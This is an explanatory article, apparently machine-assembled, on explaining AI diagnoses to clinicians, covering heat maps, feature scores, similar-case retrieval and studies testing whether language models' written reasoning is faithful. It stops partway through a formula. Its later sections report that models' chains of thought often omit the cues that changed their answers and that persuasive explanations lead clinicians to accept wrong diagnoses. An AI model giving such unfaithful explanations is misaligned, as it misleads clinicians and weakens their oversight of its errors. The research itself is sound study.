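# Explaining AI diagnoses to clinicians: faithfulness, usefulness and security

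## What clinicians are asked to check, and what counts as an explanation

An AI diagnostic system takes information about a patient, such as an X-ray, blood results or examination notes, and returns a likely diagnosis. These systems make mistakes, and hospitals and regulators often rely on a clinician to catch them. The clinician makes the final decision, and some laws require the system's advice to be presented in a form the clinician can review. An explanation is material presented with the diagnosis to support it, such as a coloured overlay on the image, a few similar past cases, a paragraph of reasoning or a list of cited documents. Developers add it to help the clinician tell a right answer from a wrong one. Whether it does so has to be tested, and the usual way of measuring success can be misleading.

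An emergency physician, for example, is looking at a chest X-ray of a patient transferred from another hospital. A doctor there treated him for a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse. The chest drain, the tube that lets this air out, is still in place and visible on the image. The AI diagnosis shown next to the X-ray is a pneumothorax on the left, and the reason given is a thin line near the top of the left lung with no lung markings beyond it. The physician will leave the drain in if she accepts the diagnosis and remove it if she doesn't. If she removes it and the AI was right, the lung may collapse again.

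Two kinds of system could have produced that screen. One is an image classifier, a neural network trained on many labelled X-rays to score each finding on a fixed list, say 0.91 for pneumothorax. It produces no words, so any reason has to come from an added method, commonly a heat map, which is a coloured overlay showing which parts of the image most affected the output. The other is a language model that reads images as well as text. It can take in the referral letter and the blood results along with the X-ray. It writes both its diagnosis and its reason a fragment of text at a time, and nothing in that process forces the reason to match whatever produced the diagnosis.

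### Faithful, plausible and correct

An explanation can be good in three separate ways. It is faithful if it describes what led the model to its answer, plausible if it convinces its reader, and correct if what it states about the patient or the image is true.

Suppose the model diagnosed a pneumothorax because the image showed a chest drain. Drains and pneumothoraces mostly appeared together in its training images, so a drain alone is now enough to produce the diagnosis. If the explanation on the physician's screen cites a thin line at the top of the lung, and there is no such line, the explanation is only plausible. A radiologist might have written it, but it is false and had no part in the diagnosis. A remark that the left collarbone is intact could be only correct, since it would persuade nobody of a pneumothorax and did not affect the output. An explanation would be only faithful if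 the diagnosis instead depended on the edge of a blanket outside the ribcage, and the explanation reported a lung edge beyond the ribs. That edge did lead to the diagnosis, but the statement is false of the patient and no physician would believe it.

Mixtures of the three are harder to handle. If the thin line is put back in the image but the tube still drives the answer, the reason given is correct and plausible and the diagnosis is right, but the explanation is unfaithful. A physician who looks for the line and finds it has done this patient no harm. But she has learned something false about the system, and the next patient with a drain and a fully expanded lung will get the same diagnosis. A heat map highlighting the tube would have been faithful but much less convincing, because a drain is a treatment, not a sign that air remains. It would also have been more useful, because it would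 have warned her that the system was relying on the tube.

The property a clinician needs therefore depends on what she can do with the explanation. If she can check the statement against the image herself, a correct statement gives her most of what she needs to decide about this patient, whatever the model based its diagnosis on. Faithfulness matters more when she cannot check the statement, or when she or her hospital must judge how far to trust the system across many patients. Plausibility makes clinicians more likely to believe an explanation, which helps only when the diagnosis is right.

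*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates faithfulness and plausibility from utility, meaning whether an explanation helps a user reach a goal such as a more accurate decision. Sun warns that a readable and persuasive explanation can still misrepresent how the model decided, and so give users unjustified confidence or hide a failure. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which written explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses presented to them, although the explanations contained a non-trivial number of errors. Bokov and colleagues conclude that persuasiveness and clinical correctness need separate evaluation, so their benchmark of AI second opinions, built on 300 published cases, scores factual grounding separately from the coherence of the reasoning.

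Neither score measures faithfulness, and readers cannot judge it from the text alone. A radiologist can check whether a statement is correct by looking at the X-ray, and a survey of physicians can show what they find plausible. But to find out whether the drain affected the model's answer, someone has to experiment on the model, such as by erasing the drain from the image and running the model again.

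### Measuring whether review works

None of the three properties guarantees that the physician will decide well, because that depends on her behaviour. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) measured physicians' behaviour in a task similar to hers. They showed eight chest X-rays to 265 physicians (138 radiologists and 127 trained in internal or emergency medicine). Each X-ray came with a short case description and diagnostic advice, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

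Radiologists performed about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and internal and emergency physicians performed about 38% better. Among the radiologists, 27.54% gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong, and 28.26% resisted the wrong advice both times. Among the internal and emergency physicians, the figures were 41.73% and 17.32%.

Average accuracy over all eight cases conceals most of this because it combines the skill of accepting good advice with the skill of rejecting bad advice. Good advice was more frequent, so the average mostly reflects the first skill, while a safety check requires the second. A participant who copied every piece of advice without looking at the X-rays would have scored six out of eight, or 75%. More than a quarter of the internal and emergency physicians, who did look at the X-rays, got four or fewer right.

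Overreliance is the acceptance of AI advice that is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking, is one possible cause. The experiment by Gaube and colleagues is a reason to keep the two separate. Labelling advice as coming from an AI made no measurable difference to diagnostic accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they believed it came from an AI, but they followed it about as much as advice they believed came from a colleague. Gaube and colleagues suggest anchoring as an explanation, in which a physician who is shown a diagnosis at the start focuses on it and looks for features that fit. If so, the problem is seeing any advice early, whether from a machine or a person. The physicians worked online with no patient at stake, and the sample skewed towards the less experienced, so the exact proportions may not hold on a hospital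 ward.

The experiment also cannot show which errors the advice caused, because the advice arrived together with the X-ray and some physicians would have missed the finding anyway. To identify the errors caused by advice, a study has to record the clinician's answer both before and after the advice. Max Schemmer and colleagues defined two rates for such a design in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their formulas. In the literature, these rates are called relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR); plainer names are the adoption rate and the resistance rate.

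- Adoption rate: of the cases where the clinician was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the clinician switched to the AI's answer.
- Resistance rate: of the cases where the clinician was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the clinician kept the right answer.

Neither rate includes cases where the clinician and the AI agree from the start. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), which uses the same two measures, excludes such cases because agreement does not clearly show that anyone relied on the system.

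In an invented example, a clinician reads 100 X-rays, records a diagnosis for each, then sees the AI's diagnosis and gives a final answer. Her initial diagnoses are right in 70 cases, and the AI's are right in 80. In one run she sees only the AI's diagnosis, and in a parallel run she also sees a reason for it.

| Clinician's first answer | AI's answer | Cases | Finally right, diagnosis alone | Finally right, diagnosis with reason |
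|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | 10 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All cases | | 100 | 77 | 79 |

With the diagnosis alone, the adoption rate is 40% (10 of 25) and the resistance rate is 80% (12 of 15). With the reason attached, adoption rises to 72% (18 of 25) and resistance falls to 40% (6 of 15). The clinician now gives up a right answer because of the AI nine times instead of three. Average accuracy still rises from 77% to 79%, so reporting only that figure would make the reasons look like a success.

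The trade is visible in a formula. For this set of cases,

final accuracy = (55 + 25 × adoption rate + 15 × resistance rate) ÷ 100.

The reasons raised adoption by 32 percentage points, which added eight correct diagnoses, and lowered resistance by 40 points, which lost six. Any explanation that makes advice more persuasive, whether the advice is right or wrong, will tend to raise overall accuracy as long as the AI is right more often than the clinician. Accepting all of the AI's advice would bring adoption to 100%, resistance to zero and accuracy to 80%, which is higher than in both runs in the table. Flawless review would reach 95%. A reviewer can therefore add at most 15 correct diagnoses to this system, all of them in the row that the resistance rate measures.

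Real experiments have produced the same divergence. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples gave an adoption rate between 0.3% and 32.9% higher than explanations based on input features. Resistance was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower than among participants who received no explanation. The intervals are wide, but the two rates moved in opposite directions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a milder version. Adding written explanations improved an overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points, but produced no measurable improvement in overriding wrong advice. Explanations may therefore fail to expose errors even when the overall measure improves.

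### When the AI is better than its reviewer

The clinician in the table was nearly as accurate as the AI, but we can no longer safely assume that on difficult cases. On 22 October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator. The system decides what to ask about the patient's history, orders tests based on the answers, then uses the results to revise its hypotheses and order more tests where needed. A simulated panel of clinical experts coordinates this work, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes.

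*SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the test behind the study. The system under test begins with a short case summary that does not reveal the diagnosis. It may then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A gatekeeper program holds the full text of the case and releases information only on request. If the text has no result for a requested test, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic one. A judge program scores the final diagnosis against the known answer on a scale of 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. The software also adds up the cost of the tests. One set of cases comes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s published case records of the Massachusetts General Hospital, and another comes from de-identified hospital records.

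On 304 of the journal's hardest cases, MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, according to 박 (2026) in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, published by the Korean outlet iNews24. General physicians reached it 22% of the time without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet search. On records of US emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. All of these encounters were simulated, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish any effect on patient outcomes. 박 also relays TechCrunch's point that in a real hospital, specialists or a joint team would handle cases this hard, rather than general physicians. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

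There is also evidence for this advantage beyond one company's simulation. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a study in which an OpenAI model, given patients' profiles and histories, made a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

An AI lead this large makes disagreement weak evidence of an AI error for a generalist, even though it is the sign she would most naturally rely on. In the hardest cases, the AI's accuracy was 83% and that of a physician with references was 36%. If we assume for simplicity that their errors are independent, the AI alone would be right in about 53 of 100 cases and the physician alone in about 6. When exactly one of them is right, it is therefore the AI nine times out of ten. If the same cases tend to defeat both, the physician's share is smaller still. With the emergency figures,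 it is the AI about four times out of five. A specialist would start from a higher accuracy and could be right in a larger share of disagreements.

With these numbers, average accuracy is an even worse guide than it was in the table. Because 53 cases depend on adoption and only 6 on resistance, a rise of about 12 points in the adoption rate would offset a fall in the resistance rate from 100% to zero. An experiment could therefore show no change in average accuracy even if clinicians no longer provided any check on the system's errors. It would also have few cases from which to estimate resistance, unless the researchers deliberately included more wrong advice than the system gives in use.

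Bokov and colleagues describe a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed more accurately with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave a first or a second opinion, but physicians and AI together did not automatically outperform the AI alone. To improve on the AI's diagnoses, the emergency physician with the chest drain on her screen has to find the few wrong diagnoses among many correct ones. Her first impression will not identify them, so the explanation would have to look different to her in those cases.

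## How explanations of a diagnosis are produced

Software can explain a diagnosis with an overlay, a bar chart, a row of past cases or a paragraph. Whether the explanation differs when the diagnosis is wrong depends on which data the software uses and how it calculates the explanation from them. Most explanations are post hoc, meaning that a method produces them after the model has given its answer.

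### Heat maps

A common way to make a heat map is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). They designed it for convolutional neural networks, which classify an image by sliding small pattern detectors across it. Each detector produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high wherever its pattern appears. Early detectors respond to simple edges and later ones to combinations of edges. The network calculates its score for each diagnosis from the last set of feature maps.

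Grad-CAM takes those last grids and applies two formulas:

α_k = (1/Z) × Σ_ij ∂y/∂A_k(i,j)

L(i,j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k × A_k(i,j))

Here y is the score for the diagnosis, A_k(i,j) is the value in row i and column j of feature map k, and Z is the number of cells in each map. The derivative in the first formula measures how fast the score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly. Averaging it over all the cells gives one weight, α_k, for the feature map. The second formula adds up the weighted feature maps cell by cell and replaces negative totals with zero.

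Suppose a network scores pneumothorax from only two feature maps, each with four cells, and the weights come out at 0.5 and −0.2.

| Cell | First feature map (weight 0.5) | Second feature map (weight −0.2) | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Top right | 4 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The software stretches this small grid over the X-ray and colours it, so the emergency physician sees a strong patch at the top right of the image and a weaker one below. A chest X-ray shows the patient as if facing the viewer, so the strong patch covers the top of the patient's left lung, where the physician would look for a pneumothorax.

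The overlay does not show which pattern the first detector responds to. It could be the edge of a collapsed lung or the plastic of a chest drain, whose tip often lies in the same area. The numbers and colours would be identical in both cases. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) illustrates the problem with a photograph whose heat maps do not explain why a network would label it either a dog or a musical instrument. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that their own method has a similar limitation, since the map locates the cat in a picture but leaves it unclear why the network chose the label "tiger cat".

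The map loses information in two other ways. Replacing negative totals with zero removes the evidence against the diagnosis, such as the −0.6 at the top left, which a physician deciding whether to doubt the diagnosis would want to see. The grid is also coarse. For the networks in the original paper it had 14 by 14 cells, so on an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide each cell covers a square about 143 pixels across, far wider than the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung.

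In many classifiers, the final step averages each feature map and adds up the averages with fixed weights. The weighted sums in the table therefore add up to the score (2.0 here, leaving aside a constant), whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, conclude that for such networks the map is an exact rearrangement of the score and cannot serve as independent evidence about the decision.

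### Testing heat maps

A saliency map should at least change when the model it explains changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. Grad-CAM maps changed, and so did plain gradient maps, which show how sensitive the score is to each pixel. But two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced almost the same maps from a fully randomised network as from the trained one. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines shapes without a trained model.

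Some of the other maps changed numerically but looked much the same. Integrated Gradients adds up each pixel's gradients as the image fades in from a blank one. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's layers, the signs of the map's values were scrambled almost at once, but the outline of a bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had been randomised. A clinician who judges such a map by its appearance could mistake a map from a broken network for a sensible explanation.

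Results on medical images are less uniform. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) applied the randomisation test to eight methods on chest X-rays. A method passed if the randomised network's maps differed from the originals at least as much as maps of two different patients do. Passing shows only that the maps depend on what the network learned. Five methods failed on images of pneumothorax and two on images of pneumonia. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed on both, contrary to the earlier finding. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images and the task, and Guided Backpropagation also passed on that paper's purpose-built tasks. A failure is therefore evidence against a method only for the kind of image and network tested, and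 a hospital would have to repeat the test on its own system.

Other tests check whether the map highlights the disease. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven methods on ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference, and three others marked the same findings as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best method. The point it highlighted most strongly fell inside the reference outline 29.4% less often than the point the three radiologists chose, and 65.9% less often for lung lesions. It did worst on small and irregular findings. On two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material), its highlighted area overlapped with the reference better than the three radiologists' outlines did.

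The network detected support devices, a category that includes chest drains, almost perfectly, but the hottest point of its map landed on the device only 35.7% of the time. This matters for the emergency physician's case because if a network relied on a drain to diagnose a pneumothorax, its map might well not highlight the drain.

Saporta and colleagues point out that poor localisation has two possible causes. The network may rely on something irrelevant, which the map shows faithfully, or it may rely on the disease while the map highlights something else. The localisation score does not distinguish between these cases. A map that correctly showed that the network based a pneumothorax diagnosis on the drain would count as a miss. These tests therefore measure agreement with radiologists, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

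Ablation tests, which remove part of the image and run the model again, can separate the two causes. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of heat maps for mammograms, describes one test for the map and another for the classifier. The first test removes between 1% and 20% of the breast pixels, once starting with those the map ranks highest and once with those it ranks lowest. If the map is faithful, the score falls more when the highest-ranked pixels are removed. If the map is uninformative, the score falls equally in both runs. The second test fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and compares the fall in the score with the fall after filling in regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast.

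Covering part of an image with a black square may lower the score because the result looks unlike the training images, not because the hidden part was important. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, describes how replacing pixels with a fixed value can distort these tests, which led researchers to fill the gap from neighbouring pixels instead. For vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, the paper recommends blocking the network's access to a patch rather than painting over it.

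Language models that read images often come with attention maps, which show how much weight the model gives each patch of the image as it writes. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested these maps by covering chest X-rays with grey, one patch at a time, and measuring how much the model's answer shifted. For three versions of the medical model MedGemma and for the general model Qwen3-VL, the correlation between attention and effect was between −0.05 and −0.17, where 1 would mean that attention ranked the patches perfectly. If anything, the highlighted patches mattered slightly less than the rest. LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but 99.1% of its answers stayed the same without the image, so the map could explain very little about them.

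On a second set of X-rays, MedGemma's correlations were close to zero instead of negative. Using fills other than grey did not produce a positive correlation. Grad-CAM maps from two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers matched radiologists' outlines clearly better than shuffled maps did, so the overlap part of the audit can detect agreement when it exists. The language models had three to eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the finding may not hold for larger ones.

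Different methods can also give different explanations of the same diagnosis. In *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, da Silva (2026) trained three networks to detect breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, then compared several ways of mapping their decisions, including LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM++. LIME masks random combinations of image segments thousands of times and fits a simple linear model to predict the network's output from the segments left visible. SHAP, which divides credit for a prediction among the inputs, also works on images. Grad-CAM++ refines Grad-CAM by weighting each grid cell separately. The table shows overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the most accurate network. The ablation column shows the average fall in the predicted probability of cancer, across all three networks, as the highest-ranked pixels are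 removed.

| Method | Overlap with pathologists' outlines | Average fall in ablation test |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| LIME, average of three segmentations | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| LIME, square grid | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 |

Grad-CAM++ agreed best with the pathologists, though its lead over SHAP in overlap was not statistically significant. SHAP was the most faithful. The best three methods highlighted partly the same areas. Overlap scores between pairs of methods ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, where the score for two areas of equal size is the fraction they share. da Silva thinks this agreement suggests that the shared regions matter to the networks, and proposes showing pathologists the areas that at least two of the three methods mark. That would filter out the quirks of a single method, but it would not necessarily warn of errors, because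 the comparison with pathologists excluded every image that the networks had misclassified. The ablation test also replaced the removed areas with the image's average value, and fixed replacements like this can distort results.

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heat maps can warn of wrong diagnoses. They trained two classifiers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, on X-rays from one American hospital, then used them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, for 303,768 decisions per classifier. For each heat map, they measured how strongly the heat was concentrated on the chest rather than elsewhere in the image. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen correct positive finding had a more concentrated map than a randomly chosen false one. Chance would give 50%. At the training hospital, Grad-CAM maps gave 48% for the convolutional network and 52% for the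 vision transformer. The same comparison using the model's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the threshold for a positive finding, gave 65% and 66%.

In Hanoi, the convolutional network's maps did better, at 62%, and more concentrated maps were more often right. At the training hospital, however, among decisions of similar confidence, more concentrated maps had been slightly more often wrong, so a rule learned there made error detection worse in Hanoi. Of the network's positive findings in Hanoi, 56.6% were false. Keeping only the more confident half lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it to 50.3%. Both classifiers' maps had passed the randomisation test. The measure is crude, since it records whether the heat falls on the chest, and a radiologist would also ask whether it falls on the right part. But heat outside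 the chest is the most obvious warning sign in a map, and it was of little use for detecting errors.

### Feature scores

Many diagnostic models take numbers, such as age, heart rate and blood results, instead of images. Their explanation is often a bar chart showing how much each input raised or lowered the prediction. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) calculates the bars with a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It removes inputs and measures how the prediction changes (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, *LLMs for Explainable AI*, 2025). An input's effect can depend on which others are present, so SHAP averages that effect over every order in which the inputs could be added.

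For example, an invented model predicts the risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from heart rate and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. With neither value, the model predicts the average risk of 10%. With lactate alone it predicts 30%, with heart rate alone 20%, and with both 60%. Lactate adds 20 percentage points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its bar is the average, 30. Heart rate adds 10 or 30, so its bar is 20. The bars add up to 50, the difference between this patient's prediction and the average risk.

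The arithmetic is faithful to the model's output in that sense, but it doesn't show how the model combined the inputs. If the two had acted separately, the prediction would have been 40%. The other 20 points came from the combination, but SHAP splits them equally between the two inputs, so a clinician cannot see that having both raised the prediction further. The bars also depend on the values used to replace missing inputs. For images, da Silva used 200 tumour-free samples as the background, and the resulting maps varied between similar-looking tissue patches. Software relies on approximations because exact calculation is rarely possible when even 20 inputs have more than a million subsets.

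If lactate has a long bar and the clinician knows that the laboratory mixed up the sample, she has good reason to reject the prediction. But the bars cannot expose an error caused by information the model never received. A patient who has just had a seizure but has no infection may have the same lactate and heart rate, and would get the same prediction and bars.

### Similar cases

A system can also support a diagnosis by showing earlier patients who resemble the current one. By its last layers, a classifier has turned the image into a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, from which it calculates the scores. The retrieval software stores this list for every image in an archive with known diagnoses. For a new image x, it calculates the distance to each archived image z:

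d(x, z) = √Σ_k (h_k(x) − h_k(z))²

where h_k is the kth number in the list. If the lists had only two numbers, and the new image were at (2, 1), an archived image at (2, 2) would be at distance 1 and one at (5, 5) at distance 5. The clinician sees the closest few with their diagnoses.

When the distances are calculated from the classifier's own numbers, the selection is evidence of which patients the model treats as alike. It does not show why, because each distance combines every number in the list. The emergency physician might notice that all her patient's neighbours have chest drains, which would be a valuable warning. But if they were also all elderly men lying down, she could not tell which resemblance mattered to the model. An ordinary classifier also does not use the archive to make its diagnosis, whereas a prototype network calculates its answer from the resemblance to stored image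 patches, much as a concept bottleneck calculates it from named findings. This requires a different architecture and new training, as da Silva notes.

A system that explains a diagnosis by showing similar images can hide evidence against that diagnosis if it retrieves only images with the predicted label. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of retrieval. Suppose a classifier labels a mole as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, but seven of the ten most similar archived images show harmless moles. Without the filter, the clinician would see those harmless moles. With it, she sees only melanomas, just as she would if all ten of the most similar images were melanomas.

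### Written explanations

Written explanations can look alike on the screen and have quite different origins.

| Kind of text | What the writer works from | Could the text have influenced the diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | The patient's data | Yes |
| Justification after the answer, by the same model | The data, the answer and the model's earlier internal activity | No |
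| Text generated from an image model's label | The image features and the label | No |
| Justification by a separate language model | Usually the image and the label | No |

In chain of thought, a language model writes its reasoning before its diagnosis. The reasoning can affect the diagnosis because the model generates each piece of text from everything before it. Bilal and colleagues class this technique as intrinsic interpretability and give the example of a model that lists symptoms, weighs possible diagnoses and then relates the two. Writing the reasoning first makes a faithful account possible but does not guarantee it, because the image is also part of the input and can determine the diagnosis directly.

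If a model gives its diagnosis before its explanation, the explanation cannot have contributed to the diagnosis. It could still be accurate, because the same network produces both and can still use the internal activity behind the diagnosis when it writes the explanation. Ordinary training does little to ensure accuracy, because it rewards text that resembles good explanations, and a convincing false explanation can resemble one as well as a true one does. Readers can check links to supporting documents, but the model can also add these after it has reached the diagnosis.

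Some systems generate a text explanation from an image classifier's label. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) built one for chest X-rays in *Fool Me Once?*. The classifier predicts a finding, and a text generator then receives that finding along with the same image features. The generator was trained on sentences from radiologists' reports, so it writes what a radiologist would probably have written about such a finding on such an image. Its text depends on the image, but the training never compares the text with the features that determined the label. If the classifier relies on a chest drain, the generator can still describe a lung edge, because radiologists' reports do.

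An explanation written by a separate language model is further removed from the classifier's computation. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images, to explain the predictions of their skin classifiers. If x is the image and f is the classifier, the label is y = f(x), and the language model draws its text from a distribution p(text | x, y), which depends on f only through the label. Two classifiers might both diagnose a pneumothorax on the emergency physician's X-ray, one because of the lung edge and the other because of the drain. The language model would receive the same image and label in both cases, so the distribution of its text would be the same and the text could not reveal which classifier was used.

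The language model is also not told whether the label is right. A request to explain why a mole is a melanoma already contains the answer, so the model will most likely list signs of melanoma, such as asymmetry, an irregular border and mixed colours. Many harmless moles have one of these signs to some degree, so the model can justify a wrong label using features that are really there. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the classifier had labelled an abnormal but benign mole as melanoma, and the explanation cited the mole's asymmetry.

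A capable language model may flag a wrong label, particularly if its instructions encourage this. That second opinion could be useful to the clinician, but it would tell her nothing more about the classifier's reasons. Developers can partly address this by giving the language model the classifier's SHAP scores along with the label. The explanation can then accurately report that lactate raised the predicted risk by 30 points. If it adds that the tissues are short of oxygen, that interpretation comes from the language model and may not correspond to anything in the classifier.

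## Testing whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

Researchers test written explanations much as they test heat maps, by changing the input and checking whether the answer changes. Several of them, including Zaman and Srivastava (2025) in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use the definition of faithfulness from a 2020 paper by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. Without examining the network's internals, an experimenter can check whether an explanation cites a finding that made no difference to the answer or omits something that did. The evidence for omissions is much stronger, because the absence of an effect is harder to interpret than its presence.

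Early tests found that language models often fail to mention what changed their answers. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to test questions, such as worked examples whose right answer always had the same letter, or an answer attributed to an expert. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the cues shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tried six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both studies used general test questions, and medical versions came later.

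### Comparing what mattered with what the model mentioned

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, looked for both kinds of mismatch at once. They used 30 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each describing a patient. A helper model, GPT-4o, split each description into about ten concepts, such as the patient's age or vital signs, and wrote a version of the question without each one. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered every version 50 times and explained their answers. For each concept C, the method compares two numbers:

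effect of C = Σ_y P(y | question without C) × ln [P(y | question without C) ÷ P(y | full question)]

mention rate of C = share of explanations implying that C influenced the answer

Here y runs over the answer options. The effect is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If a model chooses A in 90% of runs and B in 10%, and removing a concept changes those rates to 80% and 20%, the effect is 0.04. If they change to 50% and 50%, it is 0.51. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between effect and mention rate across its concepts. It is high when the explanations mention the influential concepts often and the others rarely. Ten concepts are too few for a reliable correlation, so Matton and colleagues used a statistical model that pools information across questions.

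GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The test used only 30 questions, so the scores are too uncertain to rank the models reliably (the 90% interval for Claude runs from 0.01 to 0.59), but none scored close to 1.

One question described a confused man with a body temperature of 32°C whose windows had been open all night, and asked which drug was the likely cause. Removing the cold apartment from the question changed Claude's answers the most, with an effect of 1.32 against 0.38 for the next most influential concept, yet 84% of Claude's explanations didn't mention the cold. Claude's explanations always mentioned the physical examination, which had an effect of 0.05. On a question about a blocked heart artery, GPT-3.5 always cited the imaging result, which had by far the largest effect, and almost never cited anything else. Its explanations scored 0.95 for faithfulness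 on that question, so the method can identify faithful explanations.

### Removing the cited reasons one at a time

A simpler experiment is to remove only what the model cites and check whether the answer changes. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran it on three commercial models from 2025 with 100 MedQA questions. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, each supported by an exact quotation from the question. The researchers blanked out one quotation at a time, asked again, and counted a step as causal if the answer changed. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of methods for grading clinical reasoning, calls faithfulness the clearest gap in those methods and describes this design as a template for filling it.

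The paper's sample question shows a weakness in the template. A six-month-old boy has recurrent infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. One removal blanks out the phrase "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still reports several hospital stays for bacterial infections. The model still has the information, so an unchanged answer doesn't show whether it used the infections.

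Afolabi and colleagues also counted how often removals spoiled right answers and how often they repaired wrong ones.

| Model | Right at first, of 100 | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Accuracy after removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92 | 5% | 31% | 90% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86 | 11% | 14% | 78% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 89 | 9% | 22% | 84% |

A repair rate higher than the damage rate does not show that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, because the repair rate is a share of the wrong answers and the damage rate is a share of the right ones. The researchers drew that conclusion because the repair rate was higher for every model. ChatGPT-5 had 92 right answers to lose and 8 wrong ones to repair. Damage to 5% of 92 is about 4.6 questions, and repair of 31% of 8 is about 2.5, so the removals did net harm, as the fall in accuracy from 92%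 to 90% confirms. The fall removes one reason for thinking that the cited findings did not matter, but it does not prove that they did, since random changes would also hurt a model that is nearly always right.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, put 150 MedQA questions to six models. Each model answered and named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted each concept's explicit mention from the question and asked again. Their causal faithfulness score is a simple fraction:

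score = cited concepts whose removal changes the answer ÷ all cited concepts

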